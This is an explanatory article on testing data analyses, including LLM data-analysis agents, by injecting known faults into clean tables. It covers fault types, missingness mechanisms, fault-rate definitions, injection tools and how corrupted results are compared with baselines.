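# Testing AI-assisted data analysis by corrupting clean datasets

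## What a corruption test is

A corruption test measures how sensitive a data analysis is to errors in its data. The tester runs the analysis on a table they believe is clean, adds known faults to the table, runs the same analysis again and compares the two results. The analysis might be a chart, a statistical model that predicts loan defaults, or an answer from a language model, which is a program that is trained on large amounts of text and can answer questions and write code.

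*RADAR* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark, or standard set of test questions, about flawed tables. In one small example, the task is to calculate the average fare per mile for three taxi rides.

| Ride | Distance (miles) | Clean fare ($) | Fare after the fault ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R001 | 5.3 | 18.50 | 18.50 |
| R002 | 8.2 | 25.00 | 25.00 |
| R003 | 7.0 | 28.75 | -1.00 |

On the clean table, the rides cost $3.49, $3.05 and $4.11 a mile, an average of $3.55. Replacing the last fare with -1.00 makes the same formula return $2.13 without an error message. A careful analyst would see that a taxi fare cannot be negative, drop the ride and report $3.27. Under the benchmark's rules, $3.27 is now the correct answer, because the original fare of $28.75 cannot be recovered from the rest of the table.

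A model can find corrupted values and still repair them badly. In another of the benchmark's tables, which lists Olympic medalists, Gu and colleagues replaced some ages with -1 and asked for the average age of the gold medal winners. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, found all three affected gold medals. It replaced each missing age with the athlete's average age at their other gold medals and answered 24.47, which was wrong. It could have copied the exact ages from other rows for the same athletes at the same Games.

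### The five parts

Every corruption test has a clean table, a type of fault, a rule for choosing which cells get the fault (the fault mechanism), a fault rate, a downstream task and a comparison. The downstream task is whatever uses the table afterwards. For Gu and colleagues, it is a question that a language model answers. Maurino (2025), in *How Data Quality Affects Machine Learning Models for Credit Risk Assessment*, trained ten kinds of prediction model on corrupted loan records and checked how well they still identified borrowers who defaulted.

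| Part | Gu and colleagues | Maurino |
|---|---|---|
| Clean table | 27 public tables that data scientists tidied by hand | 28,637 loans from a public dataset |
| Fault type and mechanism | One of five types, aimed at rows that matter to the question | Missing values, noise, outliers, duplicates or wrong labels, drawn from a probability distribution |
| Fault rate | At least one row or cell, at most 10% of rows | 30% or 50% of training rows |
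| Downstream task | A computed answer | A prediction of default |
| Comparison | The answer computed from the repaired table | The same models trained on clean data |

A fault rate means little until the tester says what it is a percentage of. The full taxi table has three rows and five columns (ride number, two timestamps, distance and fare), so one bad fare is 7% of the cells but 33% of the rows. If a tester corrupts 10% of the cells in a 20-column table, choosing each cell independently, about 88% of the rows end up with at least one fault. *Towards Practical Benchmarking of Data Cleaning Techniques* (2025) defines the rate as a share of all cells. In *Extending GouDa*, Restat, Conrad and colleagues (2026) apply the rate to one column at a time. Their GouDa program generates artificial tables with errors.

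### Types of fault

Most of the common faults fit in a single cell or row.

| Fault | Clean | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Empty cell | Distance 8.2 | Distance blank |
| Disguised missing value (a placeholder that reads as data) | Fare 28.75 | Fare -1.00, 9999 or "unknown" |
| Exact duplicate row | Ride R001 once | Ride R001 twice |
| Near duplicate row | Ride R001 once | A second R001 with a fare of 18.55 |
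| Two spellings of one name | "Acme Incorporated" throughout | "Acme Inc." in some rows |
| Contradictory fields | Pickup 14:30, drop-off 15:10 | Pickup 14:30, drop-off 14:10 |
| Mixed units | 5.3, in a column of miles | 8.5, the same trip in kilometers |
| Number stored as text | 18.50 | "18.50 dollars" |
| Mixed date formats | 2021-05-06 | 06/05/2021 |
| Implausible value | Resting heart rate 70 | Resting heart rate 220 |

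Some of these corruptions stop the code, so somebody notices the problem. For example, calculating an average will often fail if a column of fares contains the word "dollars". Others cause a silent error, which is a wrong result with no crash, warning or caveat. A value of -1.00 goes through the arithmetic like any other number, a duplicated ride counts twice, and software may read 06/05/2021 as either 6 May or 5 June.

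There is no agreed list of corruption types. Gu and colleagues use five: missing data, bad values (in which they include -1 and 9999), outliers, inconsistent formatting and inconsistent logic. They leave out duplicates. Restat and colleagues list twenty, sorted by how much of the table an analyst has to look at to see the fault, from a single value to several rows. Maurino includes wrong labels, where the outcome the model is supposed to learn is false.

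Even within one list, the categories of fault can overlap. When Restat and colleagues recreate a well-known dataset about beers, one of their "wrong unit" faults changes an alcohol content of 0.005 to "0.005%". If the original number is a fraction, adding the percent sign makes the stated amount a hundred times too small, so the fault changes both the format and the value.

*TrustDABench* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts its nineteen edits by whether the question can still be answered. Seven make it unanswerable, for instance by blanking the values it needs or by entering two irreconcilable values for the same fact. The other twelve, such as shuffling the rows or converting a column to another unit and updating its label, leave it answerable. How a model should respond depends on which kind of edit was made. If a cell in the taxi table is blank, the model is supposed to repair it or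 drop the ride, and then answer. Shi and colleagues blank out necessary data only after checking that there is no other way to get the answer, so the model is supposed to decline or ask for clarification. A model that always drops the bad rows and carries on can do well on the first test but has to fail the second, even though both results would be reported under "missing data".

### Models, scores and seeds

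A prediction model learns from training data, which are rows where the outcome is already known. The tester then scores it on test data, which are rows held back from training. Maurino splits the loans this way and corrupts only the training data, so his experiment shows how a model trained on bad records performs on good ones. Corrupting only the test data would instead show how a soundly trained model performs on bad input.

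The simplest score is accuracy, the share of predictions that are right:

accuracy = (true positives + true negatives) / all predictions

Here a true positive is a borrower who was predicted to default and did. Accuracy can mislead when one outcome is much more common than the other. In Maurino's original dataset, 78.2% of borrowers did not default, so a model that predicts "no default" for everyone is 78.2% accurate but identifies no defaulters. Faults in the data could make a trained model predict "no default" much more often while barely changing its accuracy.

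Other scores reveal this problem. Precision is the share of predicted defaults that really happened, recall is the share of real defaults that the model predicted, and the F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). ROC-AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the model ranks borrowers by risk. It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk than a randomly chosen non-defaulter, with ties counting half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The "no default" model above would score 0.5.

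The usual measure for models that predict a quantity is the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between the predicted and true values, regardless of direction. A model that predicted fares of $20, $24 and $30 for the three taxi rides would be off by $1.50, $1.00 and $1.25, so its mean absolute error would be $1.25. A lower value is better, unlike with the other scores.

Language models need no training on the table being tested. Gu and colleagues test them in two ways. In the first, the model receives the table as text and works out the answer in words. In the second, it acts as a data analysis agent that writes Python code, sees the output and decides what to do next, for up to five steps. Both setups require an exact match, with a tolerance of one unit in the last decimal place. On clean tables, GPT-4.1 answered 17.0% of the questions correctly by reading alone and 98.1%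 with code. This gap is a good reason to measure the clean baseline, which is the result of the same task on the uncorrupted table, because the effect of added faults is hard to see when a model already gets most questions wrong.

The result of a corruption test also depends on where the faults land. Programs that place faults at random start from a number called the random seed, which determines where the faults go, so reusing a seed reproduces the same faults. If the -1.00 in the taxi table lands on the first fare, the naive average is $2.32; on the second it is $2.49, and on the third $2.13. All three tables have the same fault at the same rate, so a result from a single seed mixes the effect of the fault with the effect of its position. Repeating the test with several seeds shows how much the result varies with position.

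### Why testers add faults instead of finding them

A corruption test starts with clean data so that the correct values are known. Restat and colleagues note that this ground truth is usually unavailable for real data, or takes great effort to create. GouDa saves a clean version alongside the corrupted one and logs each error, so a tester can check every cell. The tester can also change one thing at a time, such as the rate of missing values. With a naturally messy table, it is very hard to tell which problem caused a wrong result. Restat and colleagues add that language models have already learned the real datasets researchers commonly use, which makes comparisons on them unfair.

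Deciding what counts as a clean table takes judgment. Maurino's loan data arrived with 165 duplicated rows and some empty cells. He dropped the rows with empty cells, and the table shrank from 32,581 rows to 28,637. If the people with incomplete records differ from the rest, the baseline already describes a different set of borrowers. The experts who prepared the tables for Gu and colleagues were told to invent extra columns, consistent with the rest, wherever a source had fewer than twenty columns.

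The main weakness of a corruption test is that its faults are only as realistic as the rule that generates them. The "noise" in Maurino's test replaces a number with another drawn evenly from the column's whole range, while a person entering data is more likely to swap two digits or copy the line above. The error rates can also be unrealistic. Restat and colleagues examined three systems at one production site of a pharmaceutical and diagnostics company and found error frequencies between 0.1% and 11.5%, depending on the system and error type. Other organizations may do worse, but results at 30% and 50% are probably better read as a stress test than as a forecast of the effects of ordinary bad data.

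### Origins, and the difference from data poisoning

The idea comes from engineering. In fault injection, engineers deliberately break something, such as a network connection or a bit of memory, to see whether the rest of the system keeps working. Mutation testing, which dates from the 1970s, uses a similar method to check software tests. A programmer makes one small change to a working program, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to", and runs the tests. If they all still pass, the tests are too weak to catch that mistake. In *Statistical Learning to Operationalize a Domain Agnostic Data Quality Scoring*, Chug, Kaushal and colleagues (2021) applied this idea to data by adding noise to datasets or removing it, and checking that their data quality score changed accordingly.

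Database researchers also introduced errors deliberately, to compare data-cleaning tools. *Benchmarking Declarative Approximate Selection Predicates* (2009) describes a generator that copies clean records, such as company names, and damages a chosen share of the copies, for example by swapping words or changing "Inc." It extended an older generator used to test duplicate detection, and its output came in dirty, medium and low-error versions. Studies of cleaning tools measure whether a tool finds or repairs the errors, whereas a corruption test tracks how the errors affect the later analysis.

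In data poisoning, an attacker also corrupts tables, but chooses the changes to serve a goal, such as making a fraud detector ignore one kind of transaction. The attacker looks for the few edits that best serve that goal and tries to hide them. A model that still works when a third of its rows contain random faults may therefore fail with far fewer chosen ones, so passing a corruption test is not evidence of security. Gu and colleagues' test is closer to an attack than some, because they choose faults that make a naive calculation of the answer fail. However, they don't aim for a particular wrong answer, and a careful analyst could find a repair for each fault.

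The EU's AI Act treats the two problems separately. In the European Commission's text of *Article 15*, paragraph 5 covers data poisoning, under cybersecurity, while paragraph 4 requires high-risk AI systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies". After a postponement in 2026, the paragraph 4 duty applies from 2 December 2027 to systems in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to those under the product laws in Annex I, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a notice from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

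## How faults are defined and injected

Blanking two cells can badly distort a result or leave it unchanged, depending on which cells they are. Suppose ten people earn $10,000, $20,000, $30,000 and so on up to $100,000 a year, so their mean income is $55,000. If a tester blanks two of the incomes and averages the other eight, the result can range from $45,000 to $65,000.

### The three mechanisms

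The theory of where faults fall comes from research on missing data. In *Inference and Missing Data* (1976), the statistician Donald Rubin worked out when an analyst can safely ignore why some values are missing. Statisticians now distinguish three mechanisms, which are easiest to define with an error mask, as Jung, Chandler and colleagues do in *MechDetect* (2025). The mask is a grid the same shape as the table, with a 1 for each faulty cell and a 0 for every other cell. A mechanism is a rule that sets the probability of a 1 in each cell.

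| Mechanism | Probability that a cell is faulty | Which two incomes go blank | Expected mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completely at random | The same for every row | Any two | 55 |
| At random | Depends only on recorded values in other columns | Any two in region B | 48.75 |
| Not at random | Depends on the value in the cell itself | The two largest | 45 |

When the blanks fall completely at random, the expected mean stays at 55 because high and low incomes are equally likely to disappear. This is an average over the 45 possible pairs, and the mean from a single draw typically differs from it by about 5. The total falls from 550 to 440 on average.

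"At random" is a confusing name because these faults follow a pattern. Here, incomes are missing only in region B, where the mean income is 80. The incomes of all five people in region A (mean 30) and three of the five in region B remain in the data, so their expected mean is (5 × 30 + 3 × 80) / 8 = 48.75. An analyst who knows everybody's region can correct for this by averaging the two regional means, which gives (30 + 80) / 2 = 55 in expectation. This works because each region has five people and the blanks inside region B were random.

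The same correction only partly works if the two largest incomes are missing because they are large. The regional means are then 30 and 70, and their average, 50, recovers only half of the loss. The analyst cannot tell from the remaining table that the missing incomes were the highest.

Whether a fault counts as "at random" depends on what the analyst can see. Suppose a tester removes incomes based on region. If the tester also blanks the region of some people in region B, the analyst can no longer see why their incomes are missing, and the mechanism becomes not at random. Testers can make this change by accident when they corrupt several columns together. Listing the columns that receive faults separately from the columns that determine where the faults go helps, as in *Comparing Missing Data Methods for Estimating Average Treatment Effects Under Time-Varying Confounding* (2026).

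Each of the three labels also covers several rules. *MissMecha* (Zhou, Bouadjenek and Aryal, 2025) presents a software package with three rules for making values missing completely at random, eight for missing at random and six for missing not at random. One of the last six removes values from the top of a column, the bottom or both. With the ten incomes, removing the top two gives a mean of 45, and removing the bottom two gives 65. Removing one from each end leaves the mean at 55 but cuts the standard deviation (a measure of spread) from 28.7 to 22.9. If a tester reports only that values were "missing not at random", readers therefore cannot predict even the direction of the effect.

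### From missing values to errors of every kind

*Towards Realistic Error Models for Tabular Data* (Jung, Jäger, Chandler and Biessmann, 2025) extends Rubin's theory of missing values to other errors. It is the paper behind *tab_err*, a free software package from the Cognitive Algorithms Lab. The paper separates which cells are wrong from how they are wrong. An error model combines a mechanism, an error type and a rate, and tab_err treats a missing value as just one of the possible types. The paper renames the mechanisms erroneous completely at random (ECAR), erroneous at random (EAR) and erroneous not at random (ENAR). *CURED* (Chandler, Jäger and colleagues, 2026) summarizes them as errors that are independent of the data, depend on another column or depend on the same column, respectively.

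The same three mechanisms describe wrong values well, but wrong values bias the mean under all of them, even when chosen completely at random. Suppose a tester multiplies two incomes by ten, as if somebody had typed an extra zero. Choosing the two completely at random raises the expected mean from 55 to 154. Choosing them from region B raises it to 199, and choosing the two largest raises it to 226. When an income is blank, the other incomes can still represent it fairly, but a wrong number stays in the calculation.

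The type of fault matters as much as its position. The next table shows different faults applied to the same two people, who earn 90 and 100.

| Fault | Mean | Total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55 | 550 |
| Incomes left blank | 45 | 360 |
| Rows duplicated | 61.7 | 740 |
| Incomes multiplied by ten | 226 | 2,260 |
| Incomes written as "90k" and "100k" | Depends on the code | Depends on the code |

The last fault has at least three possible outcomes. The code may crash because it can't average text. It may convert any text to a blank, which makes the mean 45 again and turns a formatting fault into a missing-value fault. Or it may read "k" as "thousand", although the column is already in thousands, and report a mean of 19,036. A tester who groups results by fault type therefore needs to check what the analysis received. The fault can also affect values outside the chosen cells. When tab_err inserts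 values of the wrong type, it converts the entire column to a general-purpose type, which can change how later code treats the unaltered numbers.

### Inferring a mechanism from data

Ideally, a tester would find out how errors arise in real tables and inject faults the same way. This is hard for missing data because the missing values are unknown. For example, a tester can't tell from the blanks in an income field whether high earners were more likely to leave it empty.

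MechDetect, the algorithm that Jung and colleagues propose, gets around this by assuming that the analyst has the correct values as well as the error mask. For the column under study, it trains a model to predict which cells are faulty in three different setups:

- Complete: the model sees the whole clean table.
- Shuffled: the model sees the whole clean table, but the algorithm has put the column's error mask in random order.
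- Excluded: the model sees every column except the one under study.

Each setup produces ten ROC-AUC scores, one for each tenth of the data that the algorithm holds back in turn. A statistical test then checks whether the Complete scores tend to be higher than the Shuffled ones. If they don't, the algorithm classifies the errors as completely at random. If they do, it compares Complete with Excluded. If the Complete scores are clearly higher, the column's own values help to predict its errors, and the algorithm classifies the errors as not at random. Otherwise, it classifies them as at random. Because there are two tests, the algorithm halves the significance level for each.

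The ten incomes are too few to run this on, but they illustrate it. If the two largest are blank, a model given the true incomes can learn that every income of 90 or more is missing, while a model given only the region can narrow the blanks down to five people.

Jung and colleagues tested the algorithm on 101 datasets, deleting 10% to 90% of the values in a column. It identified the right mechanism 89.14% of the time on average, compared with a third for guessing. With 50% of the values deleted, median accuracy was 100% for errors at random, about 95% for errors completely at random and about 86% for errors not at random. The last figure is lower because other columns can stand in for the deleted values. If job title nearly determines income, for example, hiding the income column barely affects the model's predictions, and the algorithm wrongly concludes that income did not affect which values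 are missing.

Chandler and colleagues repeated the test with other kinds of error, such as outliers, wrong units and typos. Accuracy stayed above 92% for the two easier mechanisms, but for errors not at random it dropped to 73% for numbers and 71% for categories.

MechDetect needs the clean values, which seriously limits its use. When Jung and colleagues gave the algorithm the corrupted tables instead, the blanks in the column revealed the mask, and the median accuracy for errors completely at random fell to about zero. So MechDetect can't diagnose an ordinary table with missing values. It could help a company that has corrected a sample of its records and kept both versions, or a tester who wants to check that an injection program produced the mechanism it was set to produce.

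### Units of fault rate

It is impossible to interpret the statement that a table is "15% corrupted" without knowing the unit, the columns and the mechanism. In a table with 1,000 rows and ten columns, it could mean any of these:

| Meaning of 15% | Faulty cells | Rows with a fault |
|---|---|---|
| 15% of all cells, each hit independently | About 1,500 | About 803 |
| 15% of rows, with one fault each | 150 | 150 |
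| 15% of the values in one column | 150 | 150 |
| 15% of a chosen group of 200 rows, with one fault each | 30 | 30 |

If all the faults are in one column, an analysis that never uses that column won't change. The mechanism that determines which values are blanked also matters. In the example above, blanking two of the ten incomes always removes 20% of the column, but the mean can be 45 or 65 depending on which two are blanked.

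There is a simple formula for converting a rate per cell into a rate per row. If faults hit each cell independently with probability p, and the analysis needs k columns, then a row escapes with probability (1 − p)^k. The share of rows affected is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each cell is corrupted independently with probability p = 5%, about 5% of rows will have a fault in any given column, but about 40% (1 − 0.95^10) will have a fault in at least one of ten columns. Many statistical programs drop every row that has a blank in a column they need, so blanking 5% of cells could remove about 40% of the rows from an analysis that uses ten columns.

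The formula fails when faults cluster. *Collaborative Large and Small Language Models for Accurate and Scalable Data Repair* (2026) lists both rates for seven benchmark tables, which makes it possible to compare the prediction with the real figure. These are five of them:

| Table | Columns | Faulty cells | Faulty rows, by formula | Faulty rows, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 10 | 12.44% | 73.5% | 73.55% |
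| Walmart | 5 | 17.92% | 62.7% | 62.91% |
| Hospital | 20 | 2.67% | 41.8% | 40.70% |
| Flight | 7 | 34.51% | 94.8% | 80.13% |
| Beers | 11 | 13.93% | 80.8% | 100.00% |

The researchers corrupted Shuttle and Walmart themselves, and the formula is almost exact for both. In Flight, errors cluster in the same rows, so more rows are clean than expected. Every row of Beers has at least one error, as would happen if one whole column were in the wrong format. The same paper describes its injected errors as "missing at random", but its procedure samples cells at a target rate and uses the column's data type only to pick the kind of error, which sounds much more like "missing completely at random".

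Error rates are harder to interpret when there are several types of fault. *Quality Assessment of Tabular Data using Large Language Models and Code Generation* (Akella, Narayanam and colleagues, 2025) injects five kinds of error, each "independently at three noise levels" of 10%, 20% and 30% of cells. The 10% setting corrupts a tenth of the cells if that rate is the total for all five kinds, but about 41% if it applies to each kind separately. On the second reading, the 30% setting corrupts about 83% of cells.

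Even within one program, tab_err, the error rate has been defined in two ways. Chandler and colleagues describe it as the proportion of corrupted cells in the table, while the program's documentation defines it as the percentage of rows affected in one column. The two agree if every column gets the same rate. If half the values in one column of an eight-column table are wrong and the other columns are correct, the rate is 6.25% by the first definition and 50% by the second. The rate of duplicates is also ambiguous, because two copies added to the ten earners equal 20% of the original row count but 17% of the new table.

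### An injection procedure, step by step

A careful injection has seven steps.

1. **Save the clean table and give each row a permanent identifier.** Without one, it is hard to match rows after duplicating or shuffling them. This is also the time to look for existing errors. Restat and colleagues found that the hand-cleaned version of Beers still placed the city of Marquette in Massachusetts instead of Michigan.

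2. **Choose the columns.** The tester decides which columns receive faults and which ones influence where the faults go. The column that a model is supposed to predict needs a separate decision. *MVIAnalyzer* (2025), a study of missing values, leaves it complete. The example on the Cognitive Algorithms Lab's page for tab_err uses a famous table of iris flowers, and there the program corrupts the species code along with everything else. One flower changes from species 0 to species 0.42, which doesn't exist.

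3. **Fix the random seed and write down the software version.** Setting one seed may not be enough. In tab_err, a tester who picks specific error types has to set a seed for each of them by hand. The version matters because definitions change. In *PuckTrick* (2025), Agostini, Maurino and Spahiu describe a program that creates noise in numeric columns from a normal distribution, which favors values near the middle. The newer version that Maurino used draws them evenly instead.

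4. **Choose the rows.** The mechanism gives each row a probability or a weight. In *Imputing Missing Data in Longitudinal Life-Logging Athlete Data* (2026), for instance, weekend rows get a weight of 3 under the "at random" mechanism, so they lose more values than weekdays. The program can then pick a fixed number of cells or make an independent draw for each one. With ten incomes and a rate of 20%, independent draws hit exactly two people only 30% of the time, and hit nobody 11% of the time.

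5. **Apply the fault to the chosen cells.** Some edits change nothing. Swapping the first and last names of somebody called James James has no effect, and neither does replacing the letter "q" in a word without one.

6. **Log every edit.** A useful log has the row identifier, column, old value, new value, fault type and order of the edits. An error mask alone shows where the faults are, but not what kind they are.

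7. **Compare the two tables and calculate the realized rate.** It should cover the whole table, each column and any groups that the mechanism treats differently. The study of athletes records the overall rate and the rate for each variable, and checks that weekends really did lose more values. Rounding alone can make a difference in small tables. Jung and colleagues round the number of errors down, so a rate of 15% on ten incomes would produce one fault, or 10%. When a language model writes the faults, the rate is looser still: the documentation for YData's *LLM Synthesizer* warns that the share of badly formatted values will only be approximate.

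Comparing mechanisms fairly requires the same rate for each one. *Calculating the Expected Value of Sample Information accounting for missing data* (2026) has a formula for this, which in simplified notation is

probability for row j = G(c + G⁻¹(p₀) + g(row j))

Here p₀ is the target rate, and G is a function that turns any number into a probability. The term g raises or lowers the chance of a fault according to the row's other values. If the mechanism is not at random, g also depends on the value that may go missing. The constant c keeps the expected rate at p₀, so a tester can strengthen the link between income and missing values without adding missing values.

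Some combinations of mechanism and rate are impossible, and others defeat the purpose of the test. If all the faults have to fall in region B, which has five of the ten incomes, the tester can't blank more than five. Blanking all five leaves no incomes from region B, so the analyst can no longer correct the mean by averaging the regions.

A tester can also copy an existing pattern of errors instead of inventing a rule. *Cleaning or Recalling?* (2026) does this with Hospital, a standard benchmark in which 508 of the 509 faulty cells have a character replaced by "x". The researchers built a new table from a July 2026 registry of US hospitals, kept the original number of errors in each column and drew new positions for them. This method reproduces how often errors occur in each column but may not reproduce their causes. It also inherits any artificial features of the original, such as the repeated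 "x", which typists are unlikely to hit every time. *Towards Practical Benchmarking of Data Cleaning Techniques* uses a language model to write errors that resemble real ones. Some researchers search for the most damaging corruption instead of drawing one at random.

### Single faults, combined faults and their order

Real tables usually have several problems at once, and their combined effect isn't always the sum of their separate effects. Blanking the two largest incomes lowers the mean by 10, and duplicating those two rows raises it by 6.7. If the effects simply added, the mean would be 51.7.

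The mean depends on which fault the tester injects first. If the tester duplicates the rows and then blanks the two original incomes, the copies still hold 90 and 100, so the mean is 55. If the tester blanks the incomes first, the copies are blank too, and the mean is 45. A program that duplicates the rows and then blanks the two largest values will remove both 100s, giving a mean of 54. The tester therefore needs to log the order and specify in the mechanism whether "largest" refers to the clean table or the current one.

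Order also matters for columns that the software calculates from others. Suppose a payroll table calculates monthly pay as annual pay divided by twelve. If a fault is added to annual pay before the calculation, both columns are wrong but consistent. If it is added afterwards, the columns contradict each other, and a simple check can catch it. YData's *Error injection* always adds faults last. Its example includes a summary of payroll costs that no longer matches the detailed records. This is good for testing whether an analyst notices contradictions, but it can't show how an early error affects later calculations.

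Two faults can also land on the same cell. If a tester independently picks 10% of a column's cells for typos and 10% for blanks, about 19% of the cells will have at least one fault, and about 1% will have been picked for both. A blank erases a typo, so the log may list faults that are no longer in the table. PuckTrick has an "extended" mode that avoids this by adding new errors only to parts of the data that are still clean. Maurino used this mode to raise the fault rate from 30% to 50% in some of his loan tables. The faults at 30% are still there at 50%, so the difference between the two results reflects the extra faults rather than a new set of positions.

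A similar choice for missing values is whether to blank columns separately or together. Somebody who skips a page of a questionnaire leaves several blanks in one row. If three columns each lose 20% of their values independently, about 49% of rows are incomplete, compared with 20% if the same people skip all three questions. *The influence of missing data mechanisms and simple missing data handling techniques* (2025) therefore uses a function that can blank several columns jointly. It used a missing-data rate of 50% as a stress test because an earlier study had found no significant effect between 1% and 10%, and a high rate makes effects easier to detect.

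Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. *MVIAnalyzer* crossed four patterns of missing columns with three mechanisms and five rates, from 10% to 90%, for a total of 60 cases for a single type of fault. With five types of fault, each present or absent, there are 32 combinations before the tester varies anything else. A reasonable compromise is to test each fault alone, then a few combinations of faults that are likely to occur together.

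### What the software can control

Early programs served narrower purposes. BART, from 2015, adds errors to relational databases (sets of linked tables). Santoro, Arocena and colleagues present it in *Let's Make it Dirty with BART!* as a way to evaluate tools that repair data. Users write rules that clean data should obey, such as "two rows with the same postcode can't have different cities", and BART creates errors that break them. It can also add typos, duplicates, blanks and outliers. Rules are useful for testing repair tools because the tester knows which errors a tool could detect from the rules alone. Maurino notes that BART doesn't measure how the errors affect prediction models.

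*JENGA* (Schelter, Rukat and Biessmann, 2021) focuses on the data that a finished model receives when it makes predictions. Errors in this data can come from bugs in earlier code or from a supplier who changes a file's layout. The Jenga program adds faults such as missing values, swapped columns and wrong scales, and measures how much worse the predictions become.

Three newer programs give the tester different kinds of control:

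| | PuckTrick | tab_err | GouDa 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts from | An existing table | An existing table | Nothing: it generates the table |
| Faults | Missing values, noise, outliers, duplicates, wrong labels | Eleven types, including typos, wrong units and swapped categories, but no duplicate rows | Twenty types, including duplicates and contradictions |
| Where faults can fall | Anywhere, or in rows that meet a condition | All three mechanisms | Random positions only |
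| What the rate measures | Share of the selected rows | Share of one column | Share of one column |

PuckTrick can imitate the other mechanisms by injecting faults only into rows that meet a condition. Blanking income only for borrowers under 25 makes the faults depend on another column, and blanking it only for incomes above 90 makes them depend on the value itself. The fault rate applies to the selected rows, so a 30% rate on a fifth of the table corrupts 6% of all rows.

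Two programs can use the same word for different faults. PuckTrick defines an outlier as a value at least three standard deviations from the mean, which for the ten incomes means above 141 or below −31. By default, tab_err moves a value away from the mean by half the distance between the column's quartiles and adds a little random noise. This changes an income of 60 to about 82, which is an ordinary value in this column. Results for "outliers" from the two programs therefore aren't comparable unless the tester changes the settings. PuckTrick also marks outliers in text columns with the phrase "Puck was here". A prediction model treats the phrase as another unfamiliar category, but a language model that reads the table would probably identify it as a prank.

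Of the three, tab_err gives the most direct control over error mechanisms. It returns a corrupted copy of the table and the error mask, and can export its settings so that others can repeat the test. Its reference page describes EAR as independent of the data, which is the definition of ECAR, but the code for EAR takes another column for the errors to depend on.

People who don't write code can try tab_err through CURED, a web page where they upload a table, add errors, run a cleaning program and see which mechanism MechDetect infers. CURED accepts fewer than ten columns and fewer than 10,000 rows, so it suits teaching more than large experiments. In tests by Chandler and colleagues, the cleaning program found about 65% of the errors under every mechanism. Cleaning improved later predictions by 3.5% for errors at random, but by only 0.7% for errors completely at random. A test that used only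 errors completely at random, the simplest mechanism, would therefore have shown little benefit from cleaning.

GouDa has the opposite strengths. Because it generates the table, the tester knows that every error is intentional, but it can currently place errors only at random. Restat and colleagues plan to add the other mechanisms. Their imitation of the Beers benchmark has errors in six columns at rates between 5% and 15%, which affect 5.5% of all cells and, if the errors are independent, 44% of rows. In Beers itself, about 14% of cells and every row are faulty. The imitation has the right kinds of error, but dropping faulty rows would leave more than half of the imitation and none of the original.

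## What the corrupted result is compared with

Suppose somebody overwrites the largest of the ten incomes, $100,000, with -1. In thousands of dollars, the mean of the column falls from 55 to 44.9. Part of that difference comes from the lost income, because even a careful analyst can't calculate 55 without it. How badly the analysis did depends on what the tester compares 44.9 with.

| Comparison | Question |
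|---|---|
| Clean baseline | How much did the result change? |
| Answer from the recovered table | Did the analysis handle the fault as well as the remaining data allowed? |
| Placebo edit (a change that should leave the answer as it was, such as shuffling rows) | Would a harmless change have had the same effect? |
| Unchanged rerun | How often does the result change by itself? |
| Correct refusal | Did the analysis stop if the fault had destroyed the answer? |

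### When the clean answer is the wrong target

If nothing else in the table reveals the tenth income, a careful analyst drops that row and reports the mean of the other nine, which is 50. The lost information therefore accounts for 5 of the fall from 55 to 44.9, and nobody could avoid that part. Only the remaining 5.1, which comes from treating -1 as an income, is a mistake. A tester who used 55 as the correct answer would mark the careful analyst wrong.

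If the table also has a column of monthly pay, the analyst can multiply it by twelve to restore the missing 100, so the right answer is 55 again. Reporting 50 would then be a mistake, because it leaves out a value the analyst could have recovered.

Gu and colleagues' taxi example works the same way, and Gu and colleagues give a general definition. Let T be the clean table, Q the question and f a program that calculates the answer to Q from a table. Their corruption function, g, returns two tables:

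g(T, Q) = (Tₚ, Tᵣ)

Tₚ is the corrupted table that the system receives. Tᵣ is the recovered table, which is Tₚ after the intended repair. The right answer is

A = f(Q, Tᵣ)

In the income example, f(Q, T) is 55 and f(Q, Tₚ) is 44.9, while f(Q, Tᵣ) is 50 without the monthly column and 55 with it. The repair has to rely on what is left in Tₚ, because if the tester copied the clean values back, Tᵣ would equal T and defining it separately would be redundant. Gu and colleagues also require f(Q, Tₚ) to be wrong or undefined, so that a system can't succeed by ignoring the fault.

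Some faults make a question unanswerable. If all five incomes in region B are blank and can't be recovered from other columns, the right response to "What is the mean income in region B?" is to decline or ask for the data. Shi and colleagues give 1 point for a refusal that identifies the real problem, 0.5 for noticing the problem but answering anyway, and 0 for anything else. A system that refused every question could do well on this scale, so the tester also needs to count refusals on clean tables and after placebo edits, where refusing is wrong.

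When the tester corrupts only the training data for a prediction model, the true outcomes in the test data stay the same, so they remain the right target. A recovered table is still useful, because the tester can train one model on the clean data, one on the corrupted data and one on the recovered data. The gap between the clean and recovered versions estimates how much performance is lost because information is missing, and the gap between the recovered and corrupted versions estimates how much is lost by leaving the faults in.

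### Placebo edits and unchanged reruns

A language model can fail on a corrupted table for reasons unrelated to the fault. Any edit changes the text the model reads, and the model may also give different answers to identical text. Testing the model on a table with a placebo edit, which changes the text without introducing a fault, measures both effects together. Rerunning it on the unchanged table measures the second effect alone.

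Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, tested three models on 150 tasks in which a model turns a request into a structured call to a program. They ran each model ten times at temperature 0, a setting that makes a model choose its most likely next word. Only 0.7% to 2.7% of the tasks ever switched between right and wrong. They then changed the requests without changing their meaning, for example by collapsing extra spaces. The average scores barely moved, with Gemini 3.5 Flash staying between 80% and 82%, but the set of tasks that passed changed, which a tester who looked only at averages would have missed.

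Chen and colleagues report that rewording produced 11 to 58 times as much variation as rerunning. This overstates the difference because they compare the spread of individual task results after rewording with the spread of whole-test averages across reruns. When both spreads are measured on individual tasks, using the rerun figures in their appendix, the ratios for the three models are about 1, 2 and 4.

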